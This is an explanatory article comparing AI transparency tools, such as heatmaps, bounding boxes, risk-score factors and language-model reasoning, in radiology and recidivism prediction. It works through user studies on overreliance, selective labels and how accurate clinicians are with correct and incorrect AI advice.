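# How AI transparency tools work in radiology and in recidivism prediction

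## Transparency tools, and how hospitals and courts differ as places to use them

A transparency tool is anything shown alongside an AI system's output that helps people tell how the output arose or how far to trust it. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from X-rays and other scans, find such tools in diagnostic software. Judges find them in risk assessment instruments, which turn facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of rearrest, reconviction or missed court dates. In both professions, the AI output is advice and a person makes the decision.

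Software that reads chest X-rays might report a probable nodule, a small round growth in the lung, and mark the area that most influenced that result with a coloured patch. The radiologist can then examine that area of the image herself. If she finds only a rib crossing a blood vessel, which can look like a nodule on a flat image, she can dismiss the report. If she is unsure, she can check last year's X-ray or ask for a CT scan.

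A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial might receive a score of 8 out of 10 from the instrument, with a list of the main factors: age 22, two earlier arrests and one missed court date. The judge can check the list against the court file and ask the defence lawyer why her client missed that date. But the prediction may be wrong even if every factor is accurate, and nothing in the courtroom will show whether the defendant will miss the next date.

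### The main kinds of tool

The examples in this table are invented.

| Tool | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (saliency map) | A coloured overlay on the parts of an image that most influenced the output | Red over the lower left lung, beside the result "pneumonia" |
| Bounding box | A rectangle around the region the advice refers to | A box around a suspected rib fracture |
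| Example-based explanation | A similar past case | An earlier patient's X-ray with a confirmed collapsed lung |
| Feature contribution | A number for how much one input pushed the prediction up or down | "Age 22: +12 points" |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change in the input for the prediction to change | "With no missed court date, the risk would be low" |
| Confidence score | The model's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right | "Nodule: 83%" |
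| Published scoring table | The rule that turns facts into points and points into a score | "One earlier missed court date: 2 points" |
| Written warning | A statement of the tool's limits | "This score describes groups, not individuals" |

Heatmaps, similar cases, feature contributions and counterfactuals are explanations in the strict sense, because they give reasons for one output. Software computes a heatmap from the model's response to the image. A bounding box comes close to an explanation, but it shows only where to look, not why. A confidence score gives no reasons. Scoring tables and warnings usually describe the whole instrument and are the same for every defendant. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, call an account of a single decision local and an account of the whole system global. They also distinguish transparency from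 comprehension, because a developer can open a system to scrutiny by releasing information that few people can follow.

A model's prediction can be right when its explanation is wrong, or the other way round. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) discusses work on such cases. For example, a heatmap might highlight the shoulder on an X-ray that the model has correctly classified as pneumonia. A radiologist could then reasonably, but mistakenly, reject the diagnosis because of the heatmap.

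### Measuring the effect on users

A hospital that adds heatmaps to software that previously gave only results must choose what to measure before it can assess their effect. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies of explanations and sorted the measured quantities into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and machine. Joint performance includes accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, and the time people take to decide.

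Agreement is the share of cases in which the user's decision matches the AI's advice. Agreement alone is hard to interpret because the advice may be wrong, so researchers separate the cases by whether the advice was correct. Overreliance is following incorrect advice, as when a radiologist accepts an AI's finding of a nodule that isn't there. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a radiologist dismisses a real nodule that the AI flagged.

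Researchers measure stated trust with questionnaires, but a person's answers may not match her behaviour. A judge might think little of a risk score and follow it anyway because forty people are waiting for a hearing. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude to the whole system and reliance as what someone does with a recommendation. It argues that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

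How precisely researchers can measure reliance on an AI depends partly on when the user sees its advice. In a sequential design, the user decides alone, then sees the AI's answer and may revise her own. Researchers can then calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the AI's answer when she was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was initially right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which she and the AI independently made the same mistake. The ordinary definition counts such a case as overreliance if she keeps her answer, even though she would have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

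Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used sequential designs, in which people give an answer before seeing the AI's output. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's output arrives, and that someone who has committed to a first answer may cling to it. Without a first answer, researchers need a comparison group that works without the AI. Some then don't measure reliance and ask only whether people with the AI decide better than people alone, an approach that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls outcome-oriented.

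### The arithmetic of accuracy

Reliance and accuracy are connected by a short formula. Let q be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the user's accuracy in those cases, and b the user's accuracy in the rest. Then

final accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b

In a yes-or-no decision, people are right only if they follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. So 1 − a is the rate of underreliance and 1 − b is the rate of overreliance. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

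Here are some invented numbers for an explanation that makes people readier to follow the AI, whether or not it is right.

| | a | b | Final accuracy if q = 0.9 | Final accuracy if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 0.85 | 0.60 | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| With the explanation | 0.95 | 0.40 | 89.5% | 67.5% |

Users respond to the explanation the same way in both places, gaining 10 points of accuracy on cases the AI gets right and losing 20 on cases it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy therefore rises by 7 points where the AI is right 90% of the time and falls by 5 points where it is right half the time. If q is the share of cases the AI gets right, the gain and loss balance when 0.10·q = 0.20·(1 − q), or q = 2/3. The explanation helps above that share and does harm below it.

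A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that users have become better at spotting errors. Suppose a user cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts a random 70 per cent of it. If 90 per cent of the advice is correct (q = 0.9), her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 per cent. If she instead accepts 90 per cent, still at random, her accuracy rises to 82 per cent, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues give this as their reason for never judging an explanation by accuracy alone.

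The agreement rate alone is no better as a measure. In one of their examples, an AI gives ten recommendations, seven of them right, and the user accepts seven, an agreement rate of 70 per cent. If she accepts the seven right ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are correct.

In the table, users with the explanation reach 89.5 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 90 per cent the AI would have reached alone. Schoeffer and colleagues call it complementarity when human involvement improves on the AI alone, and they derive the minimum number of recommendations a user must accept to achieve it. If the AI is right 90 times in 100, a user who accepts only 75 recommendations overrules 25, of which at most 10 can have been wrong. She has therefore rejected at least 15 correct ones, and her accuracy cannot exceed 85 per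 cent. To beat this AI, she must accept more than 80.

All of this assumes that somebody knows q, and therefore the truth about each case. Hospitals and courts learn that truth in quite different ways.

### The two settings compared

Whether a lung nodule is present is already settled when the scan is taken, whereas a missed court date is a future event that the defendant, his employer, the bus service and the judge's own order can all still affect. Some medical AI also makes forecasts, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses health risks that guide treatment alongside recidivism risks that guide release. But when AI reads an image for present disease, the user can verify its output against evidence they can examine directly, and some researchers think the value of an explanation depends on whether it allows such verification.

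Hospitals may learn within days what a scan really showed, from a biopsy, an operation or a sharper scan. The answer is not always this reliable. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists experts' subjective reading of images among the usual sources of the labels used to train medical AI, alongside instrument measurements and stand-in variables. All of these can be wrong. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites work that found generally high levels of wrong labels in standard chest X-ray datasets. A reported q for a radiology model can therefore partly measure how often the model agrees with other fallible readers. Courts wait longer, often months for a missed hearing and years for a new conviction. The outcome they eventually record is an arrest or a conviction, which depends on police and prosecutors as well as on what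 the person did.

Time is often short in both hospitals and courts. A radiologist may spend only a minute or two on a plain X-ray, and a pretrial hearing can be just as short. Sentencing, however, usually comes weeks after a conviction, with a written report on the defendant in the file. The extra time allows a judge to correct the inputs to a score, but not to check the prediction against what the defendant later does.

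Radiologists train for years in reading images, so reading a heatmap draws on a skill they already have. To interpret "+12 points for age", judges need statistical judgement that a legal education rarely supplies. Experiments often involve neither profession. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

In a hospital, the clinician is the first audience for an explanation, and the patient mostly hears the clinician's version of it. In court, more people have a claim to an explanation. The judge wants to know how much to rely on the score, the defendant and his lawyer want to know which fact to dispute, the prosecutor may want to defend the score, and the public has an interest in how the state decides whom to lock up. Beaudouin and colleagues treat the choice of audience as one of the first steps in designing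 any explanation, and they warn that detail fit for an audit could overwhelm someone trying to reach a decision. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* raises a problem particular to courts, where judges and juries ought to be able to learn how a system produces its results but most risk assessment algorithms are proprietary. Legal duties to explain also vary by jurisdiction.

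Clinicians and judges can both overrule the AI, and both are responsible for the final decision, but they are held accountable differently. A radiologist signs her report, and an injured patient can sue her. American judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings, so a defendant's remedy is to ask for a review or to appeal. Mistaken releases are also easier to notice than mistaken detentions, because the court records when a released defendant fails to appear but cannot record whether a jailed defendant would have returned.

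### Selective labels

That missing record causes a problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues named in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. Selective labels are outcomes known for only some cases, because the decision prevents anyone from observing the others.

In this invented example, judges released 700 of 1,000 defendants and detained the other 300. Of those released, 595 appeared in court and 105 did not. A developer now runs a new risk instrument on the old files to see what it would have advised.

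| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument advises release | 620, of whom 81 missed court | 130, outcome unknown |
| Instrument advises detention | 80, of whom 24 missed court | 170, outcome unknown |

When the instrument would have jailed someone the judges released, the files show whether that person came back to court. Of the 80 such people, 24 missed court and 56 came back, so its advice would have put 56 people in jail needlessly. The files can't show whether the 130 people the judges jailed and the instrument would have released would have appeared. If all of them had, 81 of the 750 people it would release would have missed court, or 10.8 per cent. If none had, 211 would have, or 28.1 per cent. The instrument could be better than the judges or a good deal worse, and more files of the same kind would not reveal which. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of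 AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the same one-sided evidence in microlending, the making of very small loans, where nobody could say whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Developers can handle the 300 detained defendants in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to record them as having come to court, which is true in a sense because jail staff brought them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains that this label means little because the appearance results from the detention and reveals nothing about what the defendant would have done if free. A model trained on such labels could learn to treat the traits that lead judges to jail people as signs of reliability.

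They could drop the 300 instead. The model then learns to predict missed court dates only among people a judge thought fit for release, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) shows. Or they could estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files. But a judge may have jailed one of two similar men because of something the file leaves out, such as a threat he made at the hearing. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy*, every method of filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions that nobody can verify.

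Hospitals have a milder form of the problem. Patients whose scans look clear seldom go on to a biopsy, so a missed tumour can stay out of the data for a while. But the image stays on file, where a second reader can check it, and patients whose tumours grow tend to come back.

One comparison is still possible in court. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares judges who see a score with judges who do not, with the score provided in randomly chosen cases. In an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group, random assignment means that both groups contain about the same unknown number, N, who would appear in court if released. Judges without the score release 595 people who appear, so they must have jailed N − 595 who would have appeared. Judges with the score release 640 who appear, so they must have jailed N − 640. The difference does not depend on N,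 so judges with the score needlessly detained about 45 fewer people. The method assumes that how a judge reaches the decision to release a defendant does not affect the defendant's conduct. It also gives only the difference between the two groups of judges, because the number of people each group needlessly detained still depends on N.

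## Boxes and example images for physicians reading chest X-rays

Researchers who test explanations on old X-rays mostly avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because a panel of radiologists can settle each diagnosis beforehand. They can also decide how often the AI's advice will be wrong. In 2022 Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues did this to compare bounding boxes with example images. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. The results appeared in 2024 in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* briefly summarizes them.

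### What the physicians saw

The experiment ran on a website. After a questionnaire, a tutorial and a practice case, each physician read eight X-rays with advice from an assistant called ChestAId, which the website described as about as good as experts in the field.

One of the patients was a 63-year-old man who had come to the emergency department with a cough. Physicians read a note about him and then had to open his X-ray in a browser-based viewer. Once they indicated they were ready, advice appeared beside the image, with a diagnosis, a confidence score and an explanation. Some physicians received the correct diagnosis, pneumonia in the upper part of the right lung, while others received a wrong one, congestion of the blood vessels in the lungs.

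Part of the experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Physicians in one group saw a box on the man's X-ray around the area that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Physicians in the other group saw his X-ray next to a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a text explaining that ChestAId had found the two images similar. The researchers called the boxes "local" and the example images "global", because they thought a comparison with typical images showed how the tool works in general. Beaudouin and colleagues would presumably call the example images local too, because each came with one particular output.

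The physician could return to the X-ray at any time. She then accepted the advice, edited it, or discarded it and wrote her own diagnosis. Finally, she rated her confidence from 0 to 100 per cent and how useful the advice had been. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, with the two chosen at random.

Radiologists, not an AI, wrote ChestAId's advice and made its boxes and examples. The confidence score was a random number between 65 and 94 per cent, and the radiologists matched the explanation to it. They used a tight box or a textbook example for scores of 80 or more, and a looser box or an example with subtler signs of the disease for lower scores.

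The physicians always had an explanation, so the experiment can show whether boxes are better than examples but not whether either is better than no explanation. Although the physicians looked at each X-ray before the advice arrived, they did not record a first diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show how often the advice changed their minds.

### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

| | Boxes | Example images |
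|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses when the advice was correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Right diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, boxes gave a statistically significant advantage of 7.5 points. When it was wrong, they gave a disadvantage of 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers caution that they may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a real difference.

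The accuracy formula from the previous section combines the two rows. ChestAId was right in three cases out of four, so q = 0.75, and

boxes: 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5 per cent

examples: 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 = 70.5 per cent

ChestAId alone was 75 per cent accurate. Physicians shown boxes were about as accurate as if they had copied all its answers, and physicians shown example images were somewhat less accurate.

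Boxes and examples break even when 7.5·q = 2.5·(1 − q), or q = 0.25. On these estimates, boxes are the better choice unless the AI is wrong more than three times in four, and no hospital would buy such an AI. But the 2.5-point loss on wrong advice is uncertain. Even if all 429 answers to wrong advice are treated as independent, which understates the uncertainty, the true effect of boxes on those answers could be anywhere from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 6. With a loss of 11 points and the same gain on correct advice, the break-even point rises to roughly 0.6. That is still below the 0.75 in the experiment, so boxes remain the better choice even under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

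The results for individual X-rays were similar. When the advice was correct, the box group did better on six of the eight, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. The largest gap was on a rib fracture, which 64 per cent of physicians with boxes diagnosed correctly, against 46 per cent of those with examples. A fracture can be a thin line on one rib among many, and a box shows where to look for it, whereas an example image from another patient does not. When the advice was wrong, the box group did better on four X-rays and worse on four.

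Whether the advice was correct mattered far more than the kind of explanation. For one X-ray showing a collapsed right lung, 97 per cent of the physicians made the right diagnosis when the advice was correct, compared with 26 per cent when the advice was pneumonia.

The 23.6 per cent in the table does not imply an overreliance rate of 76.4 per cent. That subtraction works only for yes-or-no decisions, and here a physician could reject the wrong diagnosis and then write down another wrong one. Some would also have missed the disease without advice.

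### Simple trust

To find out why boxes helped, the researchers devised a measure they call simple trust. It is the percentage agreement or disagreement between a physician's final diagnosis and the AI's, divided by the number of seconds she spent on the advice. If full agreement counts as +100 and full disagreement as −100, a physician who agrees after 10 seconds scores +10, one who agrees after 40 seconds scores +2.5, and one who rejects the advice after 20 seconds scores −5. High scores mean fast agreement, strongly negative scores mean fast rejection, and scores near zero mean the physician took her time.

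Simple trust was higher with boxes than with examples. The difference across all cases was barely statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.048, threshold 0.05), but it also appeared when the researchers analyzed correct and wrong advice separately.

The researchers also describe simple trust as "reliance without verification". At least some of the faster agreement with boxes fits that description, because the scores for wrong advice went up, which suggests that physicians accepted advice a careful check would have exposed. Some of the speed may also have come from faster verification, since a physician with a box knows which spot to check and may need only five seconds, while a physician with an example image has to compare two whole X-rays. But if boxes had only made checking faster, physicians should also have rejected wrong advice more quickly, which would have lowered the scores for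 wrong advice.

It is less clear how much harm this did, because the two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was wrong. The evidence that boxes made physicians accept wrong advice faster is stronger than the evidence that boxes made them accept it more often. Strikingly, physicians in both groups spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on correct advice.

The researchers found no reliable difference between boxes and example images in how useful physicians thought the advice was or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A hospital that chose between the two displays by asking its staff would therefore have missed the 7.5-point difference.

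### Confidence scores and expertise

When the AI's advice was correct, the advantage of boxes depended on the AI's confidence score and on who was reading the X-ray. The next table converts the researchers' estimates into odds, the number of right diagnoses for each wrong one. A figure of 3 means the odds were three times as high with boxes as with examples.

| | AI confidence 65–79% | AI confidence 80–94% |
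|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 (not significant) |
| Other physicians | 1.1 (not significant) | 5.1 |

Boxes clearly helped radiologists when the AI's confidence appeared low, and helped other physicians when it appeared high. The researchers suggest that radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence examples, while the other physicians were especially easily swayed by high-confidence boxes.

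That is plausible. When the score was low, the example group saw an image in which the disease was hard to make out. A radiologist who finds the resemblance unconvincing has a reason to doubt the advice, even though it was right in these cases. A loose box gives her less to object to, and she is trained to search inside it. An emergency physician may not find much in a loose box, but a tight one with "90%" beside it leaves him little to search for, and he accepts the answer.

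If this is what happened, the radiologist used the box to find evidence, while the emergency physician used it as a reason to accept the advice. Accepting advice helps only when the advice is right, and the table covers only correct advice, so it can't show whether boxes around the wrong finding misled the same physicians. Another result suggests they may have been less able to tell correct advice from wrong advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, and the other physicians only 0.39 points.

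The pattern is best treated as a hypothesis. Nobody tested the explanation for it. The score and the quality of the box or example changed together, so either could be responsible. The estimate for radiologists at high confidence also favours boxes, but not by enough to rule out chance.

### How far the result carries

Simulating the assistant made it possible to control everything but made the experiment somewhat less realistic. Experts drew every box with the diagnosis in front of them, so the 7.5 points measure how much physicians gain from boxes of that kind. Software has to compute its boxes and heatmaps, which can miss the disease even when the diagnosis is right. The section on moving a model to another hospital discusses this problem.

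Most of the participants were also early in their careers. Of the 220 physicians, 180 were residents or fellows still in specialist training, and half had practised for three years or less. They had no other scans waiting, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. A tired radiologist at the end of a shift might rely more heavily on a box or ignore the software altogether, and this experiment cannot show which.

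An earlier experiment partly makes up for the lack of a group without explanations. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also used eight chest X-rays, and showed the advice with or without marks on the image. As its title indicates, physicians who were not radiologists benefited from the marks. But all of the advice was correct, so the experiment could measure only the benefit of following it.

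### Heatmaps from a biased model

The case for explanations in medicine is largely that they could help clinicians catch a model's wrong advice. Regulators hope that clinicians who can see what a prediction was based on will notice when the basis is absurd. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* connects this hope to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. A team at the university led by Sarah Jabbour tested the idea in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023.

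The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 states. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital clinicians, each participant judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. In each case they assessed three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline, six included AI predictions, and one included the opinion of an imaginary colleague. Participants were randomly assigned to see either a heatmap with each AI prediction (226 people) or the prediction alone (231 people).

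Some predictions came from a standard, reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted the bones, whose density reveals a person's age, but not the lungs. The team considered this an obvious sign of the bias.

Without AI, the participants were right in 73 per cent of their assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

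| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Participants who recognized the model's bias could have ignored it and returned to about 73 per cent accuracy. The heatmaps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 lost percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Participants were diagnosing pneumonia in old people who did not have it because the model was responding to their age, even when the heatmap showed this.

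Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician must first know that a heatmap's colours mark the parts of the image the prediction is based on, and then, when they fall on ribs and vertebrae, realise that these are a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Someone who takes the colours as decoration, or as a rough sign that the software has examined the image, will not get to the second step.

The participants were physicians who treat patients on the wards, not radiologists. They were younger than average for their profession and were answering an online survey. A radiologist might well have found a highlighted spine suspicious, which would be worth testing. But many clinicians act on an X-ray before a radiologist has read it, and a radiologist's suspicion would not help them.

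### Reports, chatbots and withheld predictions

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, May 2026) tested more kinds of explanation on far fewer people. Of its 33 participants, 15 per cent were medical students and 12 per cent specialised in radiology. They judged chest X-rays with a heatmap, a box, a written report, a chatbot, or a combination of one visual and one written format. For each format they saw one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis, so the AI was right only half the time. They also rated every format from 1 to 5. The average ratings below are for the single formats, the most popular combination and no explanation.

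| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

Participants thought heatmaps were harder to understand and slower to work with than no explanation, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. Participants liked a box and a report together best, but with that format 32 per cent of diagnoses were still false and another 20 per cent partly false. Across all formats, half of the participants trusted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

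These error rates aren't reliable enough to rank the formats. Each is based on at most 66 answers, two from each participant, and each format was shown with so few X-rays that a high error rate may only reflect a difficult image. The ratings are more reliable because every participant rated every format, but they measure only what people like.

The newer work most clearly repeats the finding that wrong AI advice does damage. Half of Wagner and Schlippe's participants accepted wrong advice, whatever explanation came with it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the Michigan team found the damage again with new participants, 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. On the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62 per cent of the time without AI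 and 50 per cent when they saw its predictions. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, but it fits the suggestion that less specialised readers are easier to sway.

In this second Michigan study, which had no heatmaps, the team tried to protect a randomly chosen group of clinicians by replacing the predictions likely to mislead them with the message "the model defers to you". The message is a simple transparency tool, since users can learn from it when the AI has no advice worth giving. Accuracy recovered only to 55 per cent, even though the team had used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no hospital could do.

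Clinicians who saw the misleading predictions treated 55 per cent of the conditions that their patients did not have. With the deferral message instead, the figure was 41 per cent, about the same as without AI (40 per cent). But clinicians who saw the message failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent without AI. Many may have taken a deferral for a no, although all of them had first confirmed, in a compulsory question, that it meant neither yes nor no.

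Newer evidence also supports the idea that an explanation can make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is right. Prinster and Mahmood's team could show this for speed but not for accuracy. The clearest numbers come from a study of medical questions rather than X-rays, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians received advice from a language model, sometimes with a supporting citation. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time without a citation and 77 per cent with one. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time without a citation and 35 per cent with one. For chest X-rays, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues report a similar danger with written explanations in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which the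 next section examines.

No participants in these newer studies saw example images. The evidence that boxes had an advantage over examples, and that this advantage varied with confidence and expertise, still comes from one experiment with eight X-rays.

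## Written reasoning from language models for radiologists

A box on an X-ray shows a radiologist where to look but doesn't give reasons for the diagnosis. Large language models, many of which also accept images, can give those reasons in ordinary sentences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help. In an online experiment in late 2025, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 answers.

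The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple-choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned 24 of them to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, which was an old model by then. Of these, 24 received only a diagnosis, 30 received a ranked list of five diagnoses, and 23 received a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought.

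### One case in three formats

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for years. According to the case text, an MRI showed a mass in the eye socket, and other scans showed enlarged lymph nodes, abnormal bone in the spine and masses in the liver. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had a uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented tissue inside the eye.

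| Format | GPT-4's output, shortened and paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | Cancer that has spread, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma there. |
| Ranked list | 1. Metastatic carcinoma: explains the liver, lymph nodes and spine. 2. Lymphoma of the eye socket: would not usually spread like this. 3. Inflammation of the eye socket: does not explain the liver. 4. Sarcoma of the eye socket: less common. 5. Sarcoidosis: the pattern is unusual. |
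| Step-by-step reasoning | Melanoma of the eye that has spread. The eye was blind for years and then became painful; MRI showed a mass; the disease is in the liver, lymph nodes and spine; long blindness suggests an old tumour; surgeons often remove an eye with severe melanoma; together these findings fit. |

The formats differ in the diagnosis as well as the explanation because the researchers gave GPT-4 a separate instruction for each format and kept whatever it produced, including its mistakes. Melanoma is missing from the list, so a radiologist who saw the list had to think of it herself, while one who saw the reasoning only had to agree. Over the 20 cases, the plain diagnosis was right in 15 (75 per cent), the first item on the list in 13 (65 per cent) and the diagnosis with reasoning in 16 (80 per cent). The right answer was somewhere on the list in 16 cases.

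### Gains in accuracy

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Reasoning against plain diagnosis | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Reasoning against list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |
| Plain diagnosis against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

Only the reasoning group did significantly better than the group without AI. Text length alone can't explain this, because the lists were longer, averaging 209 words, compared with 189 for the reasoning and 63 for the plain diagnosis. But the size of the gain is uncertain, as the advantage over no AI fell to 4.6 points (1.0 to 8.1) when the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers. Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, much as physicians in the box experiment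 had rated boxes and example images.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, with or without its help.

### Whether the reasoning exposed errors

Spitzer and colleagues think the steps let radiologists judge the advice, so that they followed it when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. The next table gives the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, counting only the first item when GPT-4 gave a list.

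| GPT-4's advice | Plain diagnosis | List | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The reasoning looks much safer than the list. Radiologists mostly accepted a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. But they followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, warns in a news item that short answers and unelaborated lists can foster misplaced confidence. The figures support this for lists but not for short answers, although these lists did include a short justification for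 each diagnosis.

The second row also casts doubt on whether radiologists were checking the steps. They followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors than when it did not. Some may have recognised the disease without reading the steps closely.

These rates also reveal where the 7.2-point advantage over a plain diagnosis came from. The number of cases behind each rate follows from the percentages and the group sizes, so the first two rows can be pooled. Radiologists followed right diagnoses 88.9 per cent of the time in the plain group and 92.4 per cent in the reasoning group. Multiplying by GPT-4's accuracy gives the share of all answers in which radiologist and AI were both right:

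plain diagnosis: 0.75 × 88.9 = 66.7 per cent

reasoning: 0.80 × 92.4 = 73.9 per cent

The 7.2-point gap accounts for the entire advantage. About 4.5 of those points come from GPT-4 being right about one more patient, and the other 2.7 come from radiologists agreeing more readily with correct advice. Cases with wrong advice added almost nothing.

The radiologists in the reasoning group rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 70 per cent of the time, but often replaced it with another wrong one. GPT-4 alone beat every group, so this group's total accuracy must have been below 80 per cent. The fifth of cases in which the advice was wrong can have contributed at most 6.1 percentage points to that total, so the radiologists can have been right in no more than about 31 per cent of them.

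The researchers knew that unequal advice could distort the comparison and tried two remedies. One was a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and each explanation was correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a right answer were still 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a plain diagnosis, and 2.8 times as high as with a list. But the adjustment assumes that all wrong diagnoses are equally easy to spot, and the patients GPT-4 misdiagnosed varied by format. It also relies on few cases, because only two of the 15 right plain diagnoses came with a faulty explanation, compared with eight of the 16 with reasoning.

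The other remedy was to keep only the cases in which the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. The percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases. Accuracy in that subset was 77.6 per cent without AI, 89.6 with a plain diagnosis, 94.0 with reasoning and 95.8 with a list, and the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this method discards the cases in which the advice made the most difference. It also can't test whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, because nearly all the advice in the subset must have been right. Radiologists who usually accept a wrong first item on a list would not otherwise have reached 95.8 per cent accuracy.

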